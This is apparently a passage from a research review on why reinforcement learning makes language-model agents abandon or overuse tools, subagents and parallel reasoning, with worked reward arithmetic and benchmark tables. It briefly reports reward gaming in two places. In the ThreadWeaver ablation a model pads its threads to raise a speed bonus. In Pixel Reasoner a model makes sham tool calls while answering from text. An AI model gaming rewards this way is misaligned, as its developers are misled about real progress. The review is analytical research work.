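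A cold start is sometimes enough for reinforcement learning to increase tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model first learned from examples to call a tool while solving Countdown puzzles. Reinforcement learning then raised its use of the tool from less than one call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy also improved. Evidently, the benefits of using the tool outweighed the drawbacks early in training.

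A developer can add a bonus for a new behaviour that doesn't increase reward at first, but the bonus's effect depends on the condition attached to it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tests a reward that adds 0.1 only when a model both calls a tool and answers correctly. This condition encourages pointless calls less, but it also makes the bonus weakest when the model is least skilled. In the running example, delegation succeeds 30 percent of the time, so a conditional bonus of 0.1 adds only 0.03 on average. The bonus would have to be more than 0.67 to offset the deficit of 0.2.

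Task selection can instead lower the reward for working alone. If the developer picks tasks on which a lone agent succeeds only 10 percent of the time and delegation succeeds 30 percent of the time, the gradient towards delegation becomes positive without any bonus. The Kimi Team's limit on critical steps has the same effect. ParaManager's developers selected tasks to keep the comparisons informative, discarding problems on which eight attempts by a larger model all succeeded or all failed. This doesn't favour delegation, and it may even remove some of the problems where helpers would matter most, the ones a single model always fails.

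The most drastic remedy is to prevent the orchestrator from doing the work itself. *AOrchestra*, from February 2026, defines an orchestrator that can only delegate a subtask or finish. For each subtask, it writes an instruction and selects the relevant context, tools and model. It cannot search, edit code or run commands itself, so it never has to discover delegation and can be trained just to delegate well. Training on expert examples raised its score on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, by 11.5 points. In a separate experiment, revising its prompt based on earlier attempts added 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5 percent. Neither method was reinforcement learning, so *AOrchestra* does not show whether restricting the orchestrator's actions prevents collapse during such training.

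Compulsory delegation would not prevent every kind of collapse. The orchestrator could still hand the whole task to one subagent, which is how Moonshot AI's help page describes serial collapse. AOrchestra's basic cycle is also serial, since it creates one subagent at each step and waits for its findings before making the next decision. Compulsory delegation can also hurt performance. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, AOrchestra solved 76 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while the simpler Mini-SWE agent solved 84 percent. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 82 percent and Mini-SWE 56 percent. The two systems differ in more than delegation, but the DeepSeek result is a reason to let an orchestrator do some work itself.

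### The same decline in tools, teammates and skills

The gradient has no term specific to helpers, so p could be the probability of any unfamiliar action that competes with a familiar one. If this account is right, models should also abandon unfamiliar actions that don't involve helpers, and researchers have observed this in several other settings.

The closest match is *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which a model could zoom in on part of a picture or select a frame from a video. After a cold start of 7,500 examples, the model used these operations in about 55 percent of attempts. Su and colleagues then trained it with a reward for correct answers only, and within 240 training steps its use of the operations fell to zero. They call this a learning trap and attribute it to two of the causes described above: the model was worse at visual operations than at reasoning in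 text, and many of the training questions didn't require them.

Their remedy was a bonus that depends on how often the model already uses the operations. If the share of attempts that use them on a given question is below a target H, each attempt that does so earns a bonus proportional to the shortfall. Unlike a bonus annealed on a fixed schedule, this one fades only as the behaviour spreads. Suppose, in the one-choice model, that the target is 0.5, the bonus equals the shortfall and visual operations lower the success rate by 0.2. Use should settle at 30 percent, where the bonus of 0.2 cancels the disadvantage. It should then rise as the model's skill improves, and pass the target once the operations are worth using without the bonus. These values are invented, but the real training run followed this pattern. Use fell for the first 50 steps, stayed level for about 150 and then climbed to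 around 80 percent.

The bonus didn't work without a suitable cold start. When a model had only a prompt describing the operations, its use of them fell from about 20 percent of attempts to zero, apparently even with the bonus, much as ParaManager's did without its cold start. Another model was trained on examples without mistakes or corrections. It used the operations increasingly often but incorrectly, ignored the error messages and answered from the text, which earned it both rewards. *Pixelis* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem. A curiosity bonus alone made a model use visual tools more often but less coherently, and adding a reward for coherence and a small penalty corrected this.

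The trap slightly lowered the scores of Su and colleagues' model, which averaged 2.5 points less across four benchmarks without the bonus than with it. Even without the bonus, the model improved on the cold-started version in all four, including a rise from 79.0 to 81.1 on V*, a test of fine visual detail. So a rising score doesn't rule out collapse, because a policy can get better at its tasks while losing a useful skill.

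Other experiments with visual tools make the loss look more reasonable. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) also describes tool use falling towards zero while accuracy improved. Rewarding successful tool use drove the rate to 100 percent but added very little accuracy. Models trained without tools from the start finished with lower accuracy, though, which suggests that the tools had helped the model learn even though it later stopped using them. Tool use does not always decline. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, a model from the same family as Su and colleagues' kept making useful zoom calls when the reward depended only on the final answer. The results varied with the base model, as we would expect if the outcome depends on the starting values of p, q1 and q0.

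A related problem occurs in teams of agents that share a single reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that some agents in such teams became "lazy". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, explains that once one agent has learned a useful policy, a second agent's experiments may disturb it and lower the joint reward. Training therefore discourages the second agent from exploring. It can likewise discourage an orchestrator that already works well alone from trying out clumsy subagents.

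In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in a pair of language models, one that planned and one that carried out the reasoning. They measured a step's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the model's prediction of the next step changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less and often returned blanks or copied the plan. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 percent despite the training.

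Zhang and colleagues trace part of this laziness to the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the short one gets three times as much weight. This favours attempts in which one agent contributes little and the conversation ends early. They claim the bias also protects short failed attempts, but their formula implies the reverse, since dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Orchestrator developers should check for this kind of bias, although it may not discourage spawning. On the museum table, the orchestrator itself takes 61 steps if it works alone but only two if it launches six subagents at once, so a preference for fewer turns would favour delegation.

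The oldest of these parallels comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy chooses among options. An option is a learned routine, such as walking to a door, together with a rule for when to stop. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes two ways in which learned options degenerate. They may shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may run in every episode while the rest go unused. Early work on a method called option-critic noted this problem and explained that basic actions are enough to solve any such task, so the agent can earn the reward without options. The method therefore added a term that discourages switching options unless the advantage is large enough, but someone has to choose the size of that term, as with a spawning bonus. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) argues that one option also comes to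 dominate because training suppresses the currently worse option before the agent has explored it properly.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested the role of exploration directly. Their agent learned to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, using option-critic with its original settings. At each position, these settings made the policy inside each option commit almost completely to the first action that looked slightly better than average. The factor corresponding to p(1 − p) then fell to nearly zero, so the policy stopped learning at that position, whether or not the action was good. In a typical option, the policy had committed to a bad action at about three fifths of the positions.

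Liu and Jing then copied a half-trained agent and continued training both copies, the first as before and the second with a random action 10 percent of the time. They tested both without the added randomness. With a single option, the first copy needed an average of 307 steps to reach the goal and the second needed 55, and the second did better in all 350 repetitions. Both copies had the same reward and learning rule, so the difference came from making the agent try actions it had abandoned. The original settings are extreme, and a language model would not normally commit to a behaviour after one slightly favourable result. But an orchestrator that has almost stopped spawning has the same problem, because it cannot be rewarded for an improvement in delegation that it never tries.

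## Parallel thinking trained with and without a reward for it

The Kimi Team did not publish a training run without its spawning reward, but Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison for parallel thinking. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same mathematics problems with and without a reward for parallel blocks. By the end of training, 13.6 percent of outputs contained at least one parallel block when the model was rewarded only for correct answers, compared with 80.3 percent when it was rewarded for parallel blocks. Zheng and colleagues also measured accuracy, so we can ask whether the version rewarded only for correct answers lost anything by working serially.

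### One model, three rewards

Each run in the comparison began with a cold start, a stage of training on worked examples, because the model doesn't write the tags otherwise. When Zheng and colleagues skipped this stage and rewarded correct answers, the parallel ratio was zero both before and after training. After the cold start, Qwen3-4B-Base opened a parallel block in 95.6 percent of its outputs. The worked examples came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the main reinforcement learning used DAPO, a harder set.

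The model has two variants. In the causal variant, parallel paths are ordinary text, so a later path can draw on an earlier one. In the structured variant, a modified attention mechanism hides the paths from one another, and only the text after them can use them all. The comparison of rewards uses the structured variant.

One run rewarded only accuracy and another rewarded parallel blocks directly. A third run alternated, using the accuracy reward in 80 percent of training steps and a tiered reward in the remaining 20 percent:

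- +1.2 for a correct answer with at least one parallel block
- +1.0 for a correct answer without one
- −1.0 for anything else

Group-relative training can magnify the 0.2 bonus, which is given in a fifth of the steps and is a tenth of the gap between right and wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and four of them contain a parallel block. Under the accuracy reward, every advantage is zero. The tiered reward produces an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the attempts with a block get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group.

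The table gives the results for the structured variant, with the sequential model in the last row for comparison. AIME and AMC are American mathematics contests, MATH is a broader set of contest problems, and the last column is the mean of the four accuracy scores.

| Training | Parallel ratio | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 95.6 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 41.7 | 71.5 | 31.7 |
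| Cold start, then accuracy reward | 13.6 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 47.1 |
| Cold start, then alternating rewards | 63.0 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 67.5 | 84.5 | 46.8 |
| Cold start, then parallel reward | 80.3 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 59.4 | 81.7 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy reward without a cold start | 0.0 | 14.8 | 18.5 | 63.6 | 83.5 | 45.1 |

Rarity can't explain the fall in branching from 95.6 to 13.6 percent, because the model began by branching almost every time. If it branched as often on the training problems as on the benchmarks, about 30 percent of its groups of eight initially included at least one attempt without a block, allowing a comparison between the two kinds of attempt. In the one-choice model, branching then declines only if attempts with a block succeed less often than attempts without one.

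The model may have written the paths clumsily at first, since it had learned to write them on school problems. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the structured variant's attention mask carries over poorly from easy problems to hard ones. When they added a round of reinforcement learning on the school problems, the mean score fell from 47.1 to 38.5. Even after practice on hard problems, the run with the parallel reward, which kept branching in most of its outputs, scored lower than the model that had never learned to branch.

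### What the lost branching cost

The accuracy-only model branched in about one output in seven and the alternating model in nearly two thirds, but they did equally well, averaging 47.1 and 46.8. Each was ahead on two of the four benchmarks. The differences on AIME are too small to interpret, because each contest has 30 problems and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each, so one percentage point is about five answers out of 480.

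The alternating model did better when measured by the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen tries. It scored 42.2 percent on the 2025 AIME, against 37.8 for the accuracy-only model, and 91.5 against 88.9 on AMC, but was slightly behind on the 2024 AIME. More branching may therefore help a model occasionally find a solution without making it more reliable.

Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that an accuracy reward is not enough to stimulate parallel thinking. But a model that rarely branches is under-spawning only if more branching would improve its results or save time. Their comparison shows no overall gain in accuracy from more branching, and it doesn't measure time. It also covers only mathematics and one model with 4 billion parameters.

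The causal variant had the best mean score, 48.9, and its training included a temporary reward for branching. Between the cold start and the main training, Zheng and colleagues ran 35 steps of reinforcement learning on the school problems. An answer earned +1 if it was correct and contained a parallel block, and −1 otherwise. They then ran 300 steps on the hard problems with a reward for accuracy alone, after which the parallel ratio was 27.3 percent. Without the early stage, the mean score was 46.6. The extra school problems probably don't explain the difference, because they raised the sequential model's score by only 0.2 points. Requiring branching for a short period apparently helped the causal variant, even though most of the branching later disappeared.

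An independent reproduction found much less benefit from the whole method. In the original results, the causal variant scored 3.8 points higher than the sequential model. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* retrained both from the same base model and found a difference of about a quarter of a point on the same four benchmarks. For the structured variant, the difference was less than one point. The reproduction used smaller training batches and only 300 of the MATH problems, which may explain part of the discrepancy. If parallel thinking gives this model so little advantage, an outcome reward would do little to preserve it.

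### A bonus removed halfway

Zheng and colleagues also removed the bonus partway through a run. For the first 200 steps, they trained the structured variant with the alternating rewards, which kept its parallel ratio high. After that, they rewarded only accuracy. The ratio fell, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME kept rising and peaked at 25.6 percent.

They interpret the parallel blocks as a scaffold. Being forced to branch makes the model try a wider range of solutions early in training and find better strategies, which it can later carry out without branching. The visual tools in *Diversity Over Frequency* seem to have helped similarly.

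The evidence for the scaffold is thin, because 25.6 percent is the highest point on a fluctuating curve from one run. Zheng and colleagues call it a 42.9 percent improvement over the baseline, which implies a baseline of 17.9 percent. Their main results give the sequential model only 14.8 percent, so they probably compared one peak with another. Measured from the implied baseline, the gain is from about 5.4 to 7.7 problems out of 30. To show that branching caused the gain, they would also need a run with another temporary source of variety, such as a bonus for unusual solutions.

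The fall in the parallel ratio is easier to interpret. After 200 steps of rewarded practice on hard problems, the model still branched less once the reward was gone. Either 200 steps were too few, or parallel paths did not help much on these problems. In the Kimi Team's curves, parallelism rises along with accuracy, but their orchestrator had a limit on critical steps to penalize working alone.

### Later blocks and repeated paths

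The model also branched later in its solutions as reinforcement learning went on. Zheng and colleagues divided the position of each block's first token by the length of the whole solution, so a block starting at token 300 of a 1,200-token solution scores 0.25. The average score rose steadily. Early in training, the model tended to open a block before it had an answer, but later it worked out an answer along a single path and then opened a block near the end.

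Zheng and colleagues describe this as a shift from exploration to checking. They argue that a weak model needs to try several approaches, but that for a stronger model, exploring early in a solution risks introducing an error. A late block can confirm the answer without affecting the reasoning that produced it. They illustrate the change with one solution from early in training and one from late in training.

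But a block's position is only indirect evidence of its purpose. A late block is also less likely to change the answer, so a reward for correct answers may not discourage it even if it checks nothing. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* gives an example from its reproduced model. The problem asks how many complex numbers have a fifth power equal to their own conjugate. The answer is seven, but the model made an algebra mistake and got eight. It then opened a parallel block near the end, and both paths repeated the mistake and confirmed the wrong answer.

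Such repetition was common. The researchers collected 1,156 parallel blocks with two paths each from their reproduced model and used GPT-5-mini to score how similar the paths were. The score was at least 0.9 for 61.81 percent of the pairs. In one case, both paths used the same geometric insight to reach a probability of 1/8 and differed only in wording. A model can therefore have a high parallel ratio while gaining little from its second path.

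The paper's explanation is that all the paths come from the same policy, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Training reinforces whatever approach most reliably gives the right answer, so each path tends to take it. The paper first presents this convergence as inherent to outcome-based training, but concedes in an appendix that the argument doesn't establish that it is inevitable. The similarity scores also come only from step 200 of training. Without scores from before reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much of the similarity was already there after the cold start, when the model had seen only easy problems that often have one obvious solution.

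It's also unclear whether the reproduced model was rewarded for branching. The paper says it was trained with outcome rewards, but the structured version opened a block in 52 to 95 percent of its outputs, depending on the benchmark. That is much closer to the rate of the original model trained with alternating rewards than to that of the one trained on accuracy alone. If branching did earn a bonus, convergence is a subtle form of spurious parallelism, because two paraphrases earn the same bonus as two different approaches.

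The proposed remedy is a further reward for paths that differ. In two of every ten steps, the model earns 0.2 for a valid parallel block and up to 0.1 for diversity, on top of 1 for a correct answer. In the main version, the diversity reward only checks whether each path starts with a different token. This crude test seems to have worked. A measure of how little vocabulary the paths share rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93, and GPT-5-mini also rated the paths as more varied. Average accuracy across seven measures rose from 49.3 to 51.3. Even with these bonuses, the parallel ratio fell during training from nearly 100 percent to about 65.

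Branching more often did not reliably raise accuracy. With one version of the diversity reward, the model branched on more than 75 percent of its attempts at the AIME problems, and its average accuracy was 49.9. With another, it branched on fewer than 45 percent and averaged 50.3.

### Rewards for finishing sooner

If parallel paths don't make answers more accurate, they may still be worthwhile because they save time. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, reward the time saved. Their model, based on Qwen3-8B, splits its reasoning into threads that can run on separate processors. After a cold start on 959 solutions that GPT-5 had rewritten into parallel form, and further training on about 17,500 of the model's own successful solutions, they applied reinforcement learning with this reward for a correct answer:

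reward = 1 + min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − (tokens on the longest path / total tokens)

A wrong answer earns nothing. If a solution has 10,000 tokens and its longest path has 8,000, then η is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.1. The longest path plays the same role as critical steps for the Kimi orchestrator.

The resulting model branched in 85.2 percent of its attempts at the 2024 AIME. Averaged over six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as a sequential model trained on the same problems (71.9 percent against 72.2), and its longest path was shorter (13,200 tokens against 15,100). Running the threads on four processors cut the average time on 50 MATH problems from 162 to 142 seconds. The savings were largest on Minerva Math, where many problems contain independent calculations, and almost absent on the 2025 AIME.

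A reward for accuracy alone would barely encourage branching in this model, since success is equally likely with or without it. *ThreadWeaver* doesn't test that prediction directly. The ablations in its main text change other parts of the training and keep the speed bonus.

One of those ablations shows how such a bonus can go wrong. The bonus grows as the longest path gets shorter relative to the total length, so a model can increase it by adding useless text to its shorter threads. Lian and colleagues normally left out the division by the standard deviation, because it can make a small bonus count as much as correctness when every attempt in a group is right. When they put it back, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 79.9 to 74.8 percent, while the total length grew from 21,100 to 30,100 tokens and the longest path from 16,900 to 18,700. By the formula, η rose from 0.20 to 0.38, even though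 users would have waited longer for answers that were less often correct.

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards branching itself and varies the size of the reward. It distinguishes subtask branches, which divide up work that all has to be done, from trial branches, which try different approaches to the same problem. The museum table would use subtask branches. The reward compares the share of a solution's tokens in each kind of branch with the average share. With a coefficient of 0.1, a correct solution one standard deviation above average earns an extra 0.2. Because the comparison is relative, this bonus doesn't disappear as branching becomes more common. The reward also includes a speed bonus like the one in *ThreadWeaver*, and some runs added a penalty when the longest path was long.

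After its cold start, the model branched in 69.3 percent of its outputs. The next table shows the parallel ratio after reinforcement learning with each coefficient.

| Coefficient | Trial bonus | Trial bonus and time penalty | Subtask bonus | Subtask bonus and time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 77.3 | 62.3 | 70.1 | 53.7 |
| 0.050 | 84.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| 0.100 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 89.6 | 96.5 |

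Branching rises with the bonus in every column. The main text has no reinforcement learning run with both bonuses at zero, so we can't tell from the table how far branching would fall without them. But when the bonus was small and there was a penalty for time, the model branched less than it had after the cold start. A time penalty might encourage parallel work, as the Kimi Team intended with its limit on critical steps, but a model that reasons in text can also finish sooner by writing less. In the run with the smallest trial bonus and the time penalty, the longest path averaged 12,100 tokens over four benchmarks, the lowest average of any run, despite the low parallel ratio.

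Without the time penalty, raising the trial bonus from the lowest to the highest setting increased the parallel ratio by 21.5 points but accuracy over three benchmarks by only half a point. The extra branching also didn't make the model faster than it had been after the cold start. *Parason* claims a speedup of about 1.7, but this is the ratio of total tokens to tokens on the longest path in the model's own solutions. With the highest trial bonus, the longest path averaged 15,700 tokens, up from 14,100 after the cold start, while the total rose from roughly 18,000 to 27,000 because much of the parallel text was additional work.

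Branching helped far more under a tight token limit. When Zhang and colleagues capped the longest path at 8,192 tokens, the model trained with the smallest subtask bonus solved 45.2 percent of the 2024 AIME and the model with the largest solved 60.3 percent. With a cap of 24,576 tokens, the gap shrank from 15.1 points to 2.5. So whether a model branches too rarely can depend on how long the user is willing to wait.

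### Rewarding the order of parallel calls

In *ParaAgent* (2026), Yue, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search for software tools and call several of them at once. The parallel branches are tool calls, so they reach outside the model, unlike the paths in a mathematics solution, but they don't give it other workers. The reward concerns the order of the calls. For example, to find a museum's opening hours, an agent may need one tool to look up the museum's ID number and another that takes this number as input. Calling both at once would save a turn, but the second call would fail without the number.

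The model writes a plan before it acts. One reward depends on whether the plan is consistent with a graph of dependencies among some 50,000 tools, and whether the model's tool calls follow the plan. This reward also depends on the quality of the final outcome, so even a good plan does not receive it if the task fails. Separate rewards cover the format of each step and the success of the whole attempt.

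Without the reward for well-ordered plans, the model's average number of turns fell from 3.76 to 3.52, whereas a tendency towards serial collapse should have raised it. Success also fell, from 49.7 to 44.6 percent on ToolBench, a large set of tool-use tasks, and from 24 to 18 percent on a second benchmark with only 50 tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may have been issuing dependent calls before their inputs were ready. The change in turns is small and the explanation is tentative, but they point to too much parallel work instead of too little.

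An untrained model doesn't automatically benefit from parallel calls. Qwen3-4B, the model that Yue and colleagues started from, completed 30.9 percent of the ToolBench tasks when it worked serially and 29.3 percent when it could make parallel calls without a plan for their dependencies. After training, it completed 59.9 percent by the same measure, with about two actions per turn. The training changed much more than parallelism, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the parallel calls alone.

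### Branching with and without the bonus

The systems' rewards, models and benchmarks differ too much to compare one system with another, so the most informative comparison is within a row. Only the first row contains a full set of runs with and without a bonus. The table leaves out other systems that work in parallel, including AsyncThink, Native Parallel Reasoner and ParallelSearch.

| System | Rewarded besides a correct answer | Parallel ratio with the bonus | Parallel ratio without the bonus |
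|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, structured variant | Parallel blocks, either directly or in a fifth of the steps | 80.3% or 63.0% | 13.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, causal variant | Parallel blocks, in an early stage only | Not in the main text | 27.3%, after 300 steps without it |
| *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* | Parallel blocks and different first tokens, in a fifth of the steps | 60–96%, depending on the benchmark | Not reported (52–95% without the diversity reward) |
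| Lian and colleagues | A longest path that is short relative to the total | 85.2% | Not in the main text |
| Zhang and colleagues | A larger share of text in branches, and speed | 53.7–98.8%, depending on the bonus and time penalty | Not in the main text (69.3% before reinforcement learning) |
| Yue and colleagues | Well-ordered plans and calls, correct format and use of the right tools | Not in the main text (about two actions per turn) | Not in the main text |

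## Cases where models use helpers without a reward for spawning

Rewarding only results doesn't always cause serial collapse. Pan and colleagues trained a small model to solve number puzzles, rewarding only correct answers, and by the end it spawned about a third more child threads than at the start. This is the best evidence that spawning can grow without a reward of its own. Two orchestrators from 2026 also use subagents heavily, but one can't work alone and the other is prompted to work in parallel.

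### Child threads in a number puzzle

The puzzle is Countdown. For 1, 4, 6 and 8 with a target of 10, one solution is (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). The parent thread might use `spawn()` to have one child continue from 8 − 6 = 2, with 1, 2 and 4 left to combine, and another continue from 8 × 6 = 48, with 1, 4 and 48 left. The first child finds the solution and returns it with `join()`, while the second returns without one. The parent then continues without the children's failed attempts in its context.

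The model learned these operations by imitation. Pan and colleagues trained it from scratch, with 228 million parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, on 500,000 searches generated by a conventional program. The program decided at random when to spawn, handing the next steps of the parent's search to children about 10 percent of the time. The examples therefore taught the model how to spawn but very little about when spawning is worthwhile, which the researchers left to reinforcement learning.

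That second stage lasted 150 steps and used group-relative training with five attempts per problem. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, with no bonus for spawning and no penalty for using tokens or time.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of child threads | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Average length of a thread, in tokens | 1,471 | 1,796 |
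| Accuracy | 75.5% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy with ten child threads imposed | 83.2% | 83.3% |

The number of child threads rose by 34.4 percent, and the last row of the table helps explain why. Supervised training had conditioned the model on the number of threads, so the researchers could set that number. When they set it to ten before any reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points that reinforcement learning later added. The model could already make good use of extra threads, so reinforcement learning only had to make it use them more often.

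In the one-choice model, this means that q1 was above q0 from the start. Spawning was also common. The model averaged six threads and presumably used more in some attempts and fewer in others, so even a group of five attempts allows a useful comparison. An orchestrator that spawns once in a hundred attempts and gives its subagents vague instructions has neither advantage.

The extra threads were so useful because they let the parallel model put additional search into fresh contexts, while a serial search has to fit into 4,096 tokens, dead ends included. Pan and colleagues trained a serial model on the same puzzle, and it solved 57.3 percent of the problems before reinforcement learning and 60.0 percent after. When they gave it examples of a wider search, with up to fifteen options at each step instead of five to match the parallel version, its accuracy before reinforcement learning fell to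 50.9 percent because the longer searches overran the context.

Reinforcement learning made both models search more, raising total token use by 20.9 percent in the serial model and 52.5 percent in the parallel one. Pan and colleagues conclude that training led the parallel model to favor broader search over deeper search, but its threads also became 22.1 percent longer. A simpler reading is that more search of any kind improved the results, and that spawning was the only way to get much more of it. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the serial model, which had less freedom to change. To keep training stable, the researchers made its penalty for drifting away from the starting policy ten times as strong as the parallel model's.

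The parallel model's advantage also depended on having enough tokens. When both models had fewer than about 4,000 tokens in total, the parallel one did worse because it used some of its tokens to manage threads. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, it solved 80.1 percent of the problems, compared with 66.6 percent for a majority vote among seven serial attempts. A reward that penalized token use could therefore have decreased the number of threads instead of increasing it.

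Even with no penalty for computation, the model used fewer threads than was most useful. The accuracy figures in the table come from tests in which the model always chose its most probable next token. When sampling with the randomness used in training, the final model solved 76.4 percent of the problems when it chose the number of threads itself and 81.9 percent when the researchers imposed ten. The model from before reinforcement learning solved 80.1 percent with ten threads imposed. So even in the clearest case of growth in spawning, the trained model still spawned too few threads when it sampled its answers.

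### Higher spending, but perhaps not more helpers

*E³-Orch* reports that an orchestrator trained without a penalty for its subagents' work spent between 24 and 82 percent more on them, measured in tokens weighted by price, than one trained with the penalty. The paper does not give the number of delegations for the run without the penalty. That number would also have to be higher if the orchestrator were taking as much help as it could get.

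The orchestrator works in rounds. It writes a milestone, such as finding the opening year and architect of each museum. It then writes a plan that splits the milestone into subtasks, states which depend on others, and assigns each one to a subagent. The software starts every subtask whose inputs are ready, so independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator reads a summary of the results and either sets another milestone or finishes.

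The orchestrator can choose between two kinds of subagent. Both run the same model with 7 billion parameters, but one has a context twice as long. During training, the orchestrator earns a reward for correct answers, a reward for plans that the software can execute, and a reward that is higher when the subagents write fewer tokens. The last two have a tenth of the weight of the first. Tokens from subagents with the longer context count double.

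The researchers removed the cost reward in a separate training run, with these results:

| Tasks | Score with the cost reward | Score without it | Cost with the cost reward | Cost without it | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3 | 50.6 | 6,200 | 11,300 | +82% |
| Household tasks and shopping | 66.5 | 65.1 | 3,300 | 5,700 | +73% |
| Research questions | 14.2 | 13.5 | 10,400 | 12,900 | +24% |

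The cost could have risen because the orchestrator delegated more subtasks, because the subagents wrote longer answers or because the orchestrator switched to the expensive subagents. On GAIA, one of the two sets of research questions, the orchestrator trained with the cost reward made 77 percent of its calls to the cheap kind. If all calls are equally long, its average call costs 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 2 = 1.23 units. Using only expensive subagents would cost 2 units per call, or 63 percent more. A partial switch to expensive subagents could therefore account for the whole 24 percent rise on research questions, even if the orchestrator delegated no more subtasks than before.

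Switching explains less of the rise on household tasks. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the orchestrator already made 68 percent of its calls to the expensive kind, so a complete switch would add only about 19 percent. The 73 percent rise in that group of tasks probably also came from longer answers or more calls, but the published figures don't separate the two.

Two examples in *E³-Orch* show that cost can differ much more than the amount of delegation. Both systems have to find which of the bishops who consecrated the subject of a certain portrait never became pope. The trained orchestrator uses nine subtasks, two of them for the expensive kind of subagent. A baseline system reaches the same answer with eleven subtasks, seven of them for the expensive kind, and uses several of those to check facts it has already found. The baseline delegates 22 percent more often, but if all the subtasks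 are equally long, it costs 64 percent more.

In the paper's training plots, the number of execution steps fell to about 27 for the full system and ended at about 36 for a baseline with ordinary group-relative training. Step counts are closer to a count of delegations than token counts are. But the baseline also samples its attempts differently, so the cost reward may not explain the whole gap.

High spending can also be a sign of poor planning. When the researchers kept the cost reward but made the orchestrator plan the whole task at once, without milestones, the cost rose by 27 to 85 percent and scores fell by 4 to 6 points. Removing the cost reward also increased spending and slightly lowered scores.

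More importantly, this orchestrator cannot carry out subtasks itself, so it never chooses between delegating and working alone. The reward for executable plans requires every step to name an available subagent, so training slightly rewards properly formed delegation. The planning prompt also includes the rule "Prefer parallelism". Depending on the benchmark, the system runs 16.7 to 40.4 percent of its subagent calls in parallel, while the baselines in that comparison run none in parallel. The researchers take this as a sign that the orchestrator has learned to find independent subtasks, but the prompt and the automatic scheduling could account for much of it. A figure from before training would help show how much of the parallelism was learned.

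The clearest result is that penalizing an orchestrator for using helpers makes it use fewer of them. In the one-choice model, the penalty acts as a negative bonus. If subagents raise the success rate by 5 percentage points but the penalty is equivalent to 8, the gradient is negative and spawning declines, even though the orchestrator gets better results with subagents. A developer who adds a penalty to prevent waste may therefore train an orchestrator that spawns fewer subagents than would give the best results.

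### An orchestrator in a project too large for one context

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates a great deal even though it can do the work itself. The project used commercial models, including several versions of Claude and GPT, without training them. It translated a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The theorem gives the conditions under which two sets of matrices describe the same family of quantum states.

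The orchestrator has tools for editing files, running commands and checking proofs, so it doesn't have to use subagents. It can hand work to specialist subagents that write proofs, search Lean's mathematical library, simplify finished code or keep a readable outline of the argument consistent with the code.

In its most common pattern, it sorts the remaining tasks into separate groups of files, launches three to five subagents at once, and continues with other work while they run. It then merges their changes and checks that the whole library still compiles. It also often sends a cheap subagent to look for useful results in the library before it assigns a difficult proof to an expensive one. In a third pattern, one agent reviews the work and another repairs it, usually for two or three rounds.

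Lu and colleagues say that the orchestrator arrived at these patterns on its own and that they "did not enforce or hint" at them. But their published system prompt includes instructions to "Delegate liberally", to break large goals into lemmas (intermediate results) that agents can prove in parallel, to delegate independent lemmas simultaneously, and to search the library before delegating any proof. With this prompt, the orchestrator was following instructions when it delegated in parallel. It may have worked this way before anyone wrote the instructions, since the project began with general-purpose agents and the supervisor added specialized roles as problems appeared.

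The passages about parallel work don't specify a number, so the orchestrator may well have chosen three to five subagents itself. The layout of the project probably influenced that choice. Two agents that edit the same file produce conflicts that take a lot of work to resolve, so it is only useful to launch as many subagents as there are separate groups of files to work on.

The size of the project also favoured delegation. The library grew to about 227,000 lines of code, and no model could hold the source papers, the outline and the library in one context. The system summarized the orchestrator's older exchanges whenever its context was nearly full. Delegating a proof to a subagent left more room in that context for the rest of the work.

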